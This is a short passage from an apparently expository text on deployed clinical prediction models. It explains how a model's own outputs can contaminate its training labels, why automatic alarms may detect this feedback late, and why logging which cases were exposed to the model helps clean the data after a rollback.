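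Automatic alarms may also come too late. Adam and colleagues (2020) tested for a rise in the share of positive cases that the model predicted correctly, since a model that creates its own positive labels will appear to find more of them. When the model had only 100 training records and an initial false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected feedback after 40 new records, but by then the false-positive rate had reached 25%. With 1,000 training records, detection took 440 new records, and the rate had barely changed. The share can also rise without feedback if the model has improved or the patients are different.

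Rolling back to an older model stops the newer model's mistakes, but the contaminated labels stay in the training pool. If the team has logged which cases were exposed to the newer model's output, it can remove them before the next update instead of guessing which labels are wrong.
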